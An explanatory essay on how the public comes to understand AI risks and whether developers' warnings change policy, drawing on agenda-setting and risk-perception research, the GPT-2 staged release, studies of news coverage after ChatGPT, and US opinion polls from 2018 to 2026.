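# How the public comes to understand AI risks, and whether developers' warnings change what happens

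## How risks become publicly known, and how to tell whether a warning mattered

Few people have seen artificial intelligence (AI) cause serious harm firsthand. Most of what the public knows about its dangers comes from news reports, films, conversation, the use of products such as chatbots, and statements by people who work in the field. Some of these statements are developer warnings, in which a company that builds AI, its leaders or its staff say publicly that the technology they build may cause serious harm. Insiders in other fields gave similar warnings earlier. Physicists warned about atomic weapons from 1945 on, and molecular biologists warned in the 1970s about experiments in their own laboratories.

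A developer's warning that its product may be dangerous makes people safer only if they notice it and believe it. Then somebody (a legislator, a regulator, a customer or the developer itself) has to do something they would not otherwise have done, and it has to work. Scholars of the news media, risk and public policy have each studied parts of this process.

### The chain of effects

A warning could matter through five steps, which together form a chain of effects:

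1. Attention: people notice the warning, in the news or elsewhere.
2. Belief: they come to think that the danger is real, or larger than they had thought.
3. Priority: they rank the issue higher against other issues. Researchers call this ranking salience, and measure it separately from belief.
4. Decision: someone with the power to act passes a law, writes a rule, delays a product or changes how they use it, and would not have done so without the warning.
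5. Reduced harm: fewer people suffer, or they suffer less, than would have been the case.

A warning can gain attention and change beliefs without changing priorities. Suppose a company sells software that copies a person's voice from a few seconds of recording, and its chief executive tells a newspaper that scammers will use it to empty bank accounts. The story leads the news for two days. A month later, more people than before tell a pollster that cloned voices are dangerous. But when asked what the government should work on, the same people name rents and hospitals, and the legislature holds no hearing.

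Suppose an official at the banking regulator also read the interview and orders banks to telephone customers before any large transfer. A decision has followed even though the public's priorities did not change. If the swindlers then switch to payment apps that the order does not cover, total losses may stay the same. A warning that works through public opinion usually follows the steps in order, but one that reaches the right official can skip some of them. Even a dramatic poll result is therefore no evidence about the last two steps.

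### How the news ranks issues

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people think are important. The original study is McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, none of whom had definitely decided how to vote. They asked each voter to name the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying. Over the same weeks, they coded the political content of the nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that supplied nearly all the town's political news. The correlation between the emphasis prominent news items gave the main issues and the emphasis voters gave them was +0.967, where +1 would be a perfect match.

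*The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, a later review by McCombs, lists the lead story on page one, large headlines and the opening slot of a television newscast among the cues editors use to signal how important a topic is. These cues affect how audiences rank the topic against others. McCombs and Shaw repeated the political scientist Bernard Cohen's remark that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is very good at telling them what to think about. Heavy coverage of a developer's warning might therefore lead people to see AI as a more important issue without changing how large they believe the danger is.

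The correlation is less conclusive than its size suggests. It covers one town and a handful of broad issues, it compares voters as a group with the media as a group, and McCombs and Shaw said that it does not prove an effect. They considered two other explanations. The first was that voters and journalists might both be responding to the same events, but they argued that voters could hardly observe a national campaign except through the media. The second was that editors might be giving audiences what already interested them. They thought this unlikely because other studies had found that journalists and audiences differed sharply over what counts as news. They also checked whether voters attended mainly to news about their own side. Among the 45 who leaned towards a candidate, 18 of 24 comparisons showed a closer match with all the news than with news about the favoured party. Their argument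 about events is weaker for AI, because people who use chatbots every day also form impressions of the technology directly.

### Why some risks alarm people more than others

Engineers and insurers usually define a risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the size of its consequences. An activity that kills one person every year and one with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of killing a thousand people both have an expected toll of one death a year, so they are equally risky by that definition, but most people judge them differently.

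The research that psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed in *Perception of risk* (*Science*, 1987) found that two groups of qualities account for much of the difference in how people see hazards. The first, dread, covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, fatal, and imposed on people who did not choose them. The second, unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science, or slow to show their effects. In one of the surveys, experts, students, members of the League of Women Voters and members of a civic club rated thirty activities and technologies on nine such qualities. Nuclear power was rated at or near the extreme on all the undesirable ones. The experts' average ratings of these qualities differed little from everyone else's, so the lay respondents had not simply misunderstood what kind of hazard it was.

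A warning that an AI system might slip out of human control, with consequences nobody can foresee, involves much more dread and unfamiliarity than a warning that the same system might treat loan applicants unfairly. This is one reason why it matters how a warning is framed, meaning which aspects of an issue it makes stand out. Two developers can warn about the same product and evoke quite different reactions if one talks about extinction and the other about jobs.

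People have long disagreed about what a warning has to supply. One view, which scholars of science communication call the deficit model, is that the public misjudges new technology because it lacks facts, so better information brings lay opinion closer to that of experts. If so, a developer's warning works by supplying facts, and it should matter little who gives it. Dietram Scheufele and Bruce Lewenstein disputed this view in *The Public and Nanotechnology* (2005). Americans knew very little about nanotechnology at the time, but many had opinions about it. Scheufele and Lewenstein argued that people in that position rely on shortcuts, such as how the media present the subject, their trust in the people involved and the values they already hold, because learning the science would take more effort than it is worth to them.

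Research on hazards gives this second view some support. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) write that a message may well pass as credible if people attribute it to independent scientists or Nobel laureates, while a press release from the nuclear industry is less readily believed. They add that an appeal to a cherished value can make listeners more tolerant of weak evidence. It is hard to predict how credible a developer's warning will seem. The developer knows the product well and seems to speak against a commercial interest, which should make the warning more believable. But the developer is also part of the industry, and a listener who distrusts the industry can hear a claim of enormous danger as a boast about a powerful product. Researchers can test the two views against each other by giving randomly chosen people the same text under different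 names, as some of the experiments on AI warnings do. Facts and shortcuts can both matter, and experts use shortcuts too. Kasperson and colleagues note cultural biases in how experts select theories, methods and data.

They wrote the article mainly to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause great public alarm while others that experts consider serious cause almost none. They borrowed the idea of amplification from communications theory. Information about a hazard passes through "stations" such as the scientist who assesses the risk, the agency that manages it, the news media, activist groups, and friends and colleagues. At each station, people drop some of the information, interpret the rest, attach values to it and pass on a changed message. Heavy coverage, open dispute among experts, dramatic presentation and loaded symbols (a mushroom cloud, a toxic dump) tend to strengthen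 concern. The process can also weaken concern. Their examples include indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, which were all well documented but drew fairly little public interest when they wrote.

Responses then spread beyond the original hazard. After bacterial contamination led Switzerland to recall and burn 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, fell by more than a quarter.

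How widely an event's effects spread depends partly on what people think it reveals about the future, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance, because everyone understands trains. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause a great deal if people take it as proof that those in charge do not understand what they are handling. An event can have high signal value without hurting anyone. Kasperson and colleagues' examples include a scientific report that chlorofluorocarbons are depleting the ozone layer, which may lead people to conclude that a new and possibly catastrophic risk exists, and the resignation of corporate officials on grounds of conscience, which may lead people to conclude that managers are hiding something. Both resemble warnings that AI developers and their staff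 have given. However, these examples are illustrations unsupported by measurements, and Kasperson and colleagues called their scheme a "fledgling conceptual framework". It is better at describing a scare afterwards than at predicting one, because an observer can label any strong reaction amplification and any weak one attenuation.

### From concern to a decision

Public concern about a problem can fade before governments act on it. In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which a domestic problem suddenly becomes prominent, holds public attention briefly, and then fades from view while still largely unresolved. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) lists his five stages: a pre-problem state; alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm; a growing awareness of what real progress would require; a gradual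 decline of interest; and a post-problem state. In the pre-problem state, experts are often already alarmed but almost nobody else is, which is the normal position of an insider who warns early. Interest later declines mainly because people realize that a solution usually requires money, or sacrifices from those who benefit from things as they are.

Peters and Hogwood compared the cycle with what government did and found that government's organizational activity peaked during the period of greatest public concern or the one immediately after. That fits the idea that public attention leads governments to act, though the timing alone doesn't rule out that officials and the public were reacting to the same problem. Critics have also faulted Downs for overlooking that institutions founded at the peak can keep attention on an issue later, so a brief burst of concern may have lasting effects if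 it produces an agency or a law.

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of why governments take up an issue when they do, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He distinguished three largely separate streams of activity: problems that people recognise, policy proposals that specialists develop, and politics, which includes elections, interest groups and the national mood. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, an available proposal and political will coincide. The core hypothesis, as Zohlnhöfer and Herweg summarise it in *Alive and Kicking at 40* (2024), is that an issue is more likely to reach the agenda if a window opens, the streams are ready to join, and a "policy entrepreneur", a person who invests effort in a particular proposal, pushes for it. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Crossley's *The opening of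 a policy window* (2022) quotes a policy analyst from Kingdon's book who compared advocates to surfers, who will miss a big wave if they aren't ready to paddle when it arrives.

A developer who only says that a product is dangerous contributes to the problem stream. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg mention the term "problem brokers" for people who present a condition as a public problem and try to get policymakers to see it that way. Without a workable proposal and politicians who have a reason to adopt it, a broker may get wide press coverage but no change in the law. An issue can also reach the agenda without leading to a decision. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts adoption as successful only when government selects an idea over its competitors and formally enacts it. In later versions of Kingdon's theory, this requires a second stage, in which political leaders assemble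 a majority through concessions and package deals. The resulting rule may differ a good deal from what the people who gave the warning asked for.

Policy windows often open after a focusing event, a sudden, visible and harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem. In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The wreck of the tanker *Exxon Valdez* caused damage that everyone could see, and public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over an oil spill law. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island had effects that were hard to see, nuclear politics was already polarized, and the results were less concrete. Kasperson and colleagues, however, credit the accident with stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and enormous costs to the industry. The accounts differ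 partly because Birkland looks at the political agenda while Kasperson and colleagues count every consequence for industry and society, so a judgment of how much an event mattered depends heavily on which outcomes are counted.

An event does not bring about a policy change by itself. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated a field of policy, and that organised groups often worked afterwards to enlarge the issue or contain it. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* (Birkland and Schwaeble, 2019) adds that the effects of such events vary over time and between fields. A warning has less influence than an oil spill because it concerns damage that nobody can yet see. Its effect may come later, if people who took it seriously have a proposal ready when an accident gives them the chance to pass it.

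Waiting for an accident before acting makes it harder to change course, as David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harms to say which change to make or to justify the expense. By the time the harms are plain, firms have invested, users depend on the product, and change is slow and expensive. This problem is known as Collingridge's dilemma. A developer's warning is an attempt to supply some of the missing knowledge while change is still easy. But the developer is also forecasting, and a strict rule based on a wrong forecast has its own drawbacks. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can correct later.

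### Assigning causes

Suppose a legislature passes a law on some technology a year after its developers warned about it. During that year, a new product reached millions of users, newspapers reported several cases of misuse, and a neighbouring country passed its own law. Any of these events, or several together, could have led the legislators to act.

The harm a warning prevented is the harm that would have occurred had developers kept silent, minus the harm that occurred after they warned. With enough effort, somebody can count the harm that occurred, but nobody can observe how much would have occurred without the warning. Nor can anybody observe what attention, belief, priority and decisions would have been without it.

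A warning's effect is easy to overestimate or underestimate. If regulators act in time and the harm never comes, the people who warned look as if they had exaggerated, because the outcome is the same as if the danger had never been real. Companies also choose when to warn, and one that expects regulation may do so to influence the rules. In that case, the prospect of a law caused the warning. Historians write mainly about warnings that became famous, so a collection of well-known cases will make warnings seem more effective than they are.

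Four sorts of evidence can help show whether a warning mattered, and the simplest is timing. A warning cannot have caused a decision that officials had already made. A sharp change within days of a warning, in a week with little other news, at least suggests that the warning had an effect. McCombs and Shaw lacked this kind of evidence because they collected their news items and interviews over nearly the same weeks, so they could not show whether the coverage or the interviewees' views changed first.

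Another way to judge whether a warning mattered is to compare it with a similar case where the warning was absent or few people heard it, such as a country where the same warning got little coverage, or a similar technology whose makers said nothing. Birkland makes this kind of comparison across four kinds of disaster. No two cases match exactly, so the conclusion is only as strong as the reasons for treating them as alike.

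Survey experiments can show whether a warning changes people's beliefs and, less reliably, their priorities. Researchers show different messages to large, randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. If the answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference can be attributed to the message. But respondents usually read one message and answer a few minutes later, without seeing competing news stories or hearing counterarguments. Researchers also can't randomly assign warnings to governments, so they can't use this method to test whether warnings change government decisions.

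The best evidence of whether a warning influenced a decision is usually the decision-makers' own records, such as minutes, drafts, letters and votes. Private records from the time deserve more weight than speeches and memoirs, because a politician may cite a famous scientist to defend a choice made for other reasons. Scholars often use these records for process tracing, which means reconstructing step by step how a decision came about. Most studies in Kingdon's tradition are case studies, and Zohlnhöfer and Herweg warn that these can slide into story-telling and confirmation bias. They recommend hypotheses that the evidence could refute. For example, the claim that a warning led to a law would be weaker if a draft of the bill was older than the warning, or if the minutes of the decisive meetings didn't mention it.

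## Learning from releases and from the news: GPT-2 in 2019 and ChatGPT in 2022

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release it in full. A language model is a program that has learned to predict the next word in a text, which lets it write text one word at a time. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists four malicious uses that worried the company: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money).

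OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, the training code and the dataset of 8 million web pages. It published a much smaller version and a technical paper. GPT-2's text was unusually fluent for the time but unreliable, and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI judged about half of the samples on familiar topics reasonable. The company called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but thought that withholding it would limit how many organisations did so at first and give people in the field time to discuss how to publish such work.

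Researchers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. From May it called this a staged release, and it gave selected partners in AI and security research early access to the larger versions.

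### How researchers and the press reacted

*OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, describes a debate on Twitter and Reddit after the announcement and a flurry of news stories about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". OpenAI had written more mildly of "concerns about malicious applications", so journalists strengthened the message as they passed it on, much as Kasperson and colleagues would have expected.

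People who knew the field were divided. The same magazine also ran *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. A day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on fast.ai, made the case for releasing the model, since that side had had little thoughtful input. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, thought the risks deserved a debate but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

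Others suspected that OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 to generate hype. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, discusses that accusation. The writer did not doubt the technical advance. In late 2016, the writer had searched an earlier dialogue system's output for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context, and was shocked to read a whole GPT-2 story about English-speaking unicorns. A reader could therefore accept that the model was impressive and still distrust OpenAI's reason for withholding it.

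### What OpenAI found, and who followed its example

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's own account of the nine months. The company monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no direct misuse. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believed media attention to the announcement had caused the discussion. If they were right, an early effect of the warning was to interest potential abusers in GPT-2.

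In November, OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but skilled groups such as state agencies are hard to monitor. Solaiman and colleagues knew of several governments that had experimented with language models. OpenAI's research partners had also shown that misuse was feasible. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, although OpenAI pointed out that a person had picked some of the samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute adapted the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI became more willing to publish the full model because readers found its text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version, at 6.91 compared with 6.72 on a ten-point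 scale.

Several other developers also restricted the release of their models. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released GROVER in steps, the company Hugging Face held back some of its internal models, and AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. OpenAI's influence is clearest in the case of Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich who had rebuilt GPT-2 and announced that he would publish it, then changed his mind after talking with researchers. The other developers might have been cautious anyway, and the evidence that they were following OpenAI comes mainly from OpenAI.

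Students at Brown University published a model similar to GPT-2, partly to show that it could be done. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated its model, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. By November, other organisations had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI completed its staged release anyway, to give the field a test case.

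Interest in staged release continued after GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report on large general-purpose models, recommends that outsiders audit a model during a staged release. It also recommends that a neutral third party choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. Anthropic's restricted release of its model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is a later example of giving selected users access first. But in 2019 the practice depended on each developer's goodwill, and a few students could undo it by reproducing the withheld model.

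### False alarm, early alarm or rehearsal

In the fable, a boy raises false alarms about a wolf until the villagers ignore a true one. Accusing OpenAI of crying wolf means claiming that GPT-2 was never dangerous and that OpenAI's warning about it would make people take later warnings less seriously.

The lack of visible misuse fits the first claim, but the delay may also have kept the model away from abusers, or they may have used it where OpenAI could not see. The delay is less likely to have prevented much, because comparable and larger models were public by November and OpenAI still saw no sign of a campaign, though it had only a few months to look. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that low-skilled abusers were a less immediate threat than the company had thought. The concern was therefore exaggerated for this model in that year.

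The case that the alarm was early is stronger. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that it was still difficult to make a language model produce convincing messages without much human oversight. They expected somebody to eventually build an easy public tool for producing text in bulk, which unskilled people could then misuse, but they could not say when. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022, was such a tool, and news stories about AI-assisted email fraud became more common after the launch. OpenAI's list had included phishing, but not cheating in school exams, which was another common worry after the launch. News stories about fraud do not measure how much fraud there is, so they support the forecast only weakly.

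"Rehearsal" is closest to OpenAI's own account of what it was doing, and it describes the results fairly well. The company came away with a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased systems, a public dataset for research on detecting machine-written text, and some knowledge of how quickly others could catch up. It also testified in Congress about synthetic media. None of this shows that the public came to believe in the danger or gave it higher priority. OpenAI measured how convincing GPT-2's articles were, but its August and November updates contain no figures on whether anyone believed its warning. The second half of the cry-wolf charge, that people lost trust, has no measurement to support it either. Some listeners suspected hype from the beginning, before the warning could have proved false.

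### Learning by using

By 2023 OpenAI was arguing that people learn about AI by experiencing it. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published that February, it wrote that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. On this view, a developer should release successively more powerful systems so that people, policymakers and institutions can "personally experience the benefits and downsides of these systems", adapt the economy and put regulation in place. OpenAI added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it very difficult to plan without that experience.

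If that is right, people learn more about AI risks from using a product than from reading a warning. Someone who has watched a chatbot invent a source understands its reliability better than they would from a press statement. Gradual release would also offer a way out of Collingridge's dilemma, because if each system is only a little more capable than the last, people learn about harms while the technology is still fairly easy to change. The argument is weaker for rare or catastrophic harms, because millions of people can use a system every day without encountering them.

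In 2019 OpenAI gave society time to adjust by holding models back. In 2023 it hoped to achieve the same by putting them into use. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a blog post written in reply, objected that this works only if the next system does not arrive too soon. It argued that a developer who took gradualism seriously would release one system, wait until society had fully adapted and researchers had learned everything they could from it, and only then release another. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot the following February.

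Releasing a model also puts pressure on competitors. After ChatGPT appeared, the *New York Times* reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had issued a "code red" over the threat to its search business. OpenAI acknowledged this risk in its essay, listing "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that could make it change its plans for continuous deployment, but it did not say how anyone would recognise when the race had become unsafe. In a later statement, *AI progress and recommendations*, the company expressed confidence that society "finds ways to co-evolve with the technology". Whether people can keep up depends on the speed of the whole industry, which one company can increase more easily than it can reduce.

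### What ChatGPT did to the news

Far more people could read about ChatGPT than had ever read about GPT-2. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage in the six months before and after the launch. They used Google searches to collect articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, eight based in the United States, five in Britain and five in India. After removing duplicates, they had 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, containing 49,120 sentences about it.

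Software then labelled the "semantic frames" in each sentence. A semantic frame is the type of situation a word calls to mind, together with the roles in it, which is narrower than "framing" as used so far. The word "warning", for instance, evokes a speaker warning somebody about a topic. Ryazanov and colleagues picked out the frames about danger, such as warnings, weapons, theft and risky situations. These rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all frames, and the share of articles with at least one rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

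That is a modest change in the share of AI stories that mentioned danger. The number of stories grew much more, from an average of 132 a month to 842. (The abstract reports a tenfold rise in attention, but the monthly averages rose a little over sixfold.) These figures imply that articles with at least one danger frame went from about 50 a month to about 380. So someone reading the news at random saw AI presented as a danger far more often, mainly because there was much more news about AI.

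The frame counts may understate the change in tone. Two people also read 400 sentences that contained danger frames, half from each period, and judged what part AI played in each. One classed AI as the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other did so in 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, but vague references to "AI risks" also roughly doubled. In both periods, about 1.9% of articles mentioned AGI.

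The warning frame occurred 37 times before ChatGPT's launch and 845 times after it, and its share of all frames tripled. These counts include warnings from many sorts of people, not just developers; some came from artists who object to image generators. The second period also included March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the product from the effect of what people said about it. Google's search results may also favour recent articles, which would somewhat overstate the rise in volume.

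Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 articles that mentioned AI, of which 74 were really about it. Three academics divided up the 74 and classed an article as concerned with risk only if risk was central to its argument. Thirty-one articles dealt with short-term risks, such as racial bias in facial recognition, and 11 with long-term or existential ones. Risk was not central to the other 32. The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, and most of the growth was in articles on short-term risk. The sample is small enough that a few prolific writers can shift the totals, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on long-term risk.

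### Which risks the news reports

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, examined a larger set of articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in six countries. They had a language model, GPT-4o, pick out 12,385 articles that reported harm from AI and sort the harms into seven categories. The model agreed well with human coders on a test sample. Four of the categories show how much countries differ:

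| Share of articles on AI harms that mention each risk | Economy, inequality, environment | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |
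| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |

News outlets in the United States and South Africa covered economic and environmental harms most often, while those in the other four countries most often covered malicious use. American outlets published almost two-thirds of the articles, so the figures for the smaller countries are less certain.

Allaham and colleagues compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Right-biased outlets mentioned economic and environmental harms in 25.7% of their articles on AI harms, against 36.7% for left-biased ones. Right-biased outlets more often mentioned malicious use (43.1% against 36.2%) and discrimination and toxic content (36.1% against 24.9%), though they supplied fewer than 500 of the 7,893 American articles. On discrimination, they complained about chatbots skewed against conservatives and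 about Google's Gemini depicting the American founders as people of colour. Left-biased outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour and about the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman, Porscha Woodruff, after a facial recognition error. Readers of either kind of outlet could come to believe that AI discriminates, yet want opposite things done about it.

Human extinction takes up little of this coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same three researchers, widened the search to 27 countries and found existential risk in 7.24% of 16,312 articles on AI harms, or under 3% of all 42,853 AI articles collected. Societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation appeared in 50.6% of the articles on harms. Right-biased outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-biased ones (9.1% against 6.8%). However, GPT-4o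 was much less accurate at this finer sorting and put about 15% of the test items in a plainly wrong category, so a gap of two percentage points deserves little weight. Both studies also used the same news database over the same period, so they do not independently confirm each other.

### Who gets quoted

Journalists covering a technical subject need people to explain it, and the people who build the technology are an obvious choice. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen examined British coverage of AI in *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018). As Ryazanov and colleagues summarise it, they were concerned that industry's perspective dominated while activists, academics and the general public got less attention. A 2019 follow-up covering 30 years of British and American news found that 70% of the space given to AI scholars went to the ten most cited, and that academics got less coverage than experts from industry.

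Ryazanov and colleagues think ChatGPT made this worse. After the launch, frames for statements rose from about 2.5% to 3.5% of the total, and frames for leadership from about 0.6% to 1.1%. But they did not record who was speaking, and a leadership frame may refer to a president or legislator as well as a chief executive. In the Swedish opinion pages, academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles and people from companies wrote 15. This does not contradict the British result, because opinion pages publish people who want to argue a case, while reporters choose whom to interview.

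A developer who wants to warn the public therefore starts with an advantage that most critics of the industry lack.

### What counts of articles leave out

Content analyses count the articles that editors publish, so a story that leads a website for a day counts the same as one that nobody opens. Most of the articles in these studies come from free websites, which leaves out the *New York Times* and other outlets that require a subscription. The counts also don't cover television, conversation or a reader's own experience with a chatbot.

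It is also unclear which way the influence ran. Google searches for AI rose at about the same time as the number of articles, so editors may have been responding to their readers' curiosity as much as arousing it. McCombs and Shaw had the same difficulty in 1968. Bruinsma and colleagues cite Swedish research published in 2013, in which issues that got more coverage in traditional news media tended to become more important to the public over time. It is therefore plausible that coverage made AI seem more important to the public, but it remains unclear whether people who read more about AI's dangers came to believe in them. Answering that requires surveys, and pollsters were asking about AI both before and after ChatGPT.

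## What people believe about AI risk, 2018 to 2026

Pollsters have asked Americans about the dangers of AI in many ways, and the answers vary so much that a writer can find a figure to support nearly any claim about public opinion. The most reliable evidence of change comes from questions that one organisation has repeated in the same words. If the wording and method stay the same, a shift larger than sampling error probably means that opinions have changed.

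In 2018, the year before GPT-2, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, surveyed 2,000 Americans about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. Few people had used anything like a modern chatbot at the time. According to AI Impacts, which keeps a list of such surveys, more respondents expected a bad outcome (34%) than a good one (26%). The 34% includes 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned human extinction. Another 21% expected a neutral outcome, and 18% did not know.

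The same survey asked Americans whether they agreed that AI and robots require careful management, a statement taken from Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. In the United States 82% agreed, compared with 88% across the EU, where agreement ranged from 75% in Romania to 96% in the Netherlands. About the same share disagreed in both places, and most of the gap comes from the larger share of Americans who had no answer (12%, compared with 5% in the EU). The statement is very easy to agree with, so the results reveal little about how worried people were, but they give no sign that Americans were unusually fearful before ChatGPT.

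### Unease since 2021

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) contains the longest of the repeated survey series. Since 2021, Pew has asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. It most recently surveyed 3,488 adults in late June 2026.

| "More concerned than excited" | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
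|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Almost all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Within a few months, ChatGPT became widely known, news stories about AI multiplied, and scientists and executives issued a burst of warnings, so this series can't be used to separate their effects. The total has stayed between 50% and 52% since then.

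Although the total stayed flat, concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. The older group's figure fell in every survey, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance. The share of young adults who were more excited than concerned also fell, from a quarter in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), produced with Bentley University, reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Pew's total barely changed over the same period. The two polls' questions measure different things, and somebody can think AI does about as much good as harm and still feel uneasy about how much of it there is.

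Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recorded the sharpest recent change. Interviewers telephoned 1,397 adults in March 2026, and 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share expecting more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. Some of the increase for daily life probably came from people who had been undecided, because the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. In the April 2025 poll, 60% of people in households earning over $200,000 expected more good than harm, compared with 38% of all adults (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025).

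Quinnipiac's 55% and Gallup's 39%, from the same year, are hard to compare because the questions differed. Gallup offered a middle answer, equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose, while Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose a side or decline to answer. Quinnipiac also asked about people's own lives, while Gallup asked about society. That should have raised Gallup's figure relative to Quinnipiac's, because Americans tend to expect worse for society than for themselves. In *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues found that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, but only 31% expected one on themselves.

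In Quinnipiac's March survey, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more likely to be very excited (12% compared with 3%). Self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of actual knowledge, but the pattern doesn't fit well with the deficit model's assumption that the public is alarmed because it lacks facts.

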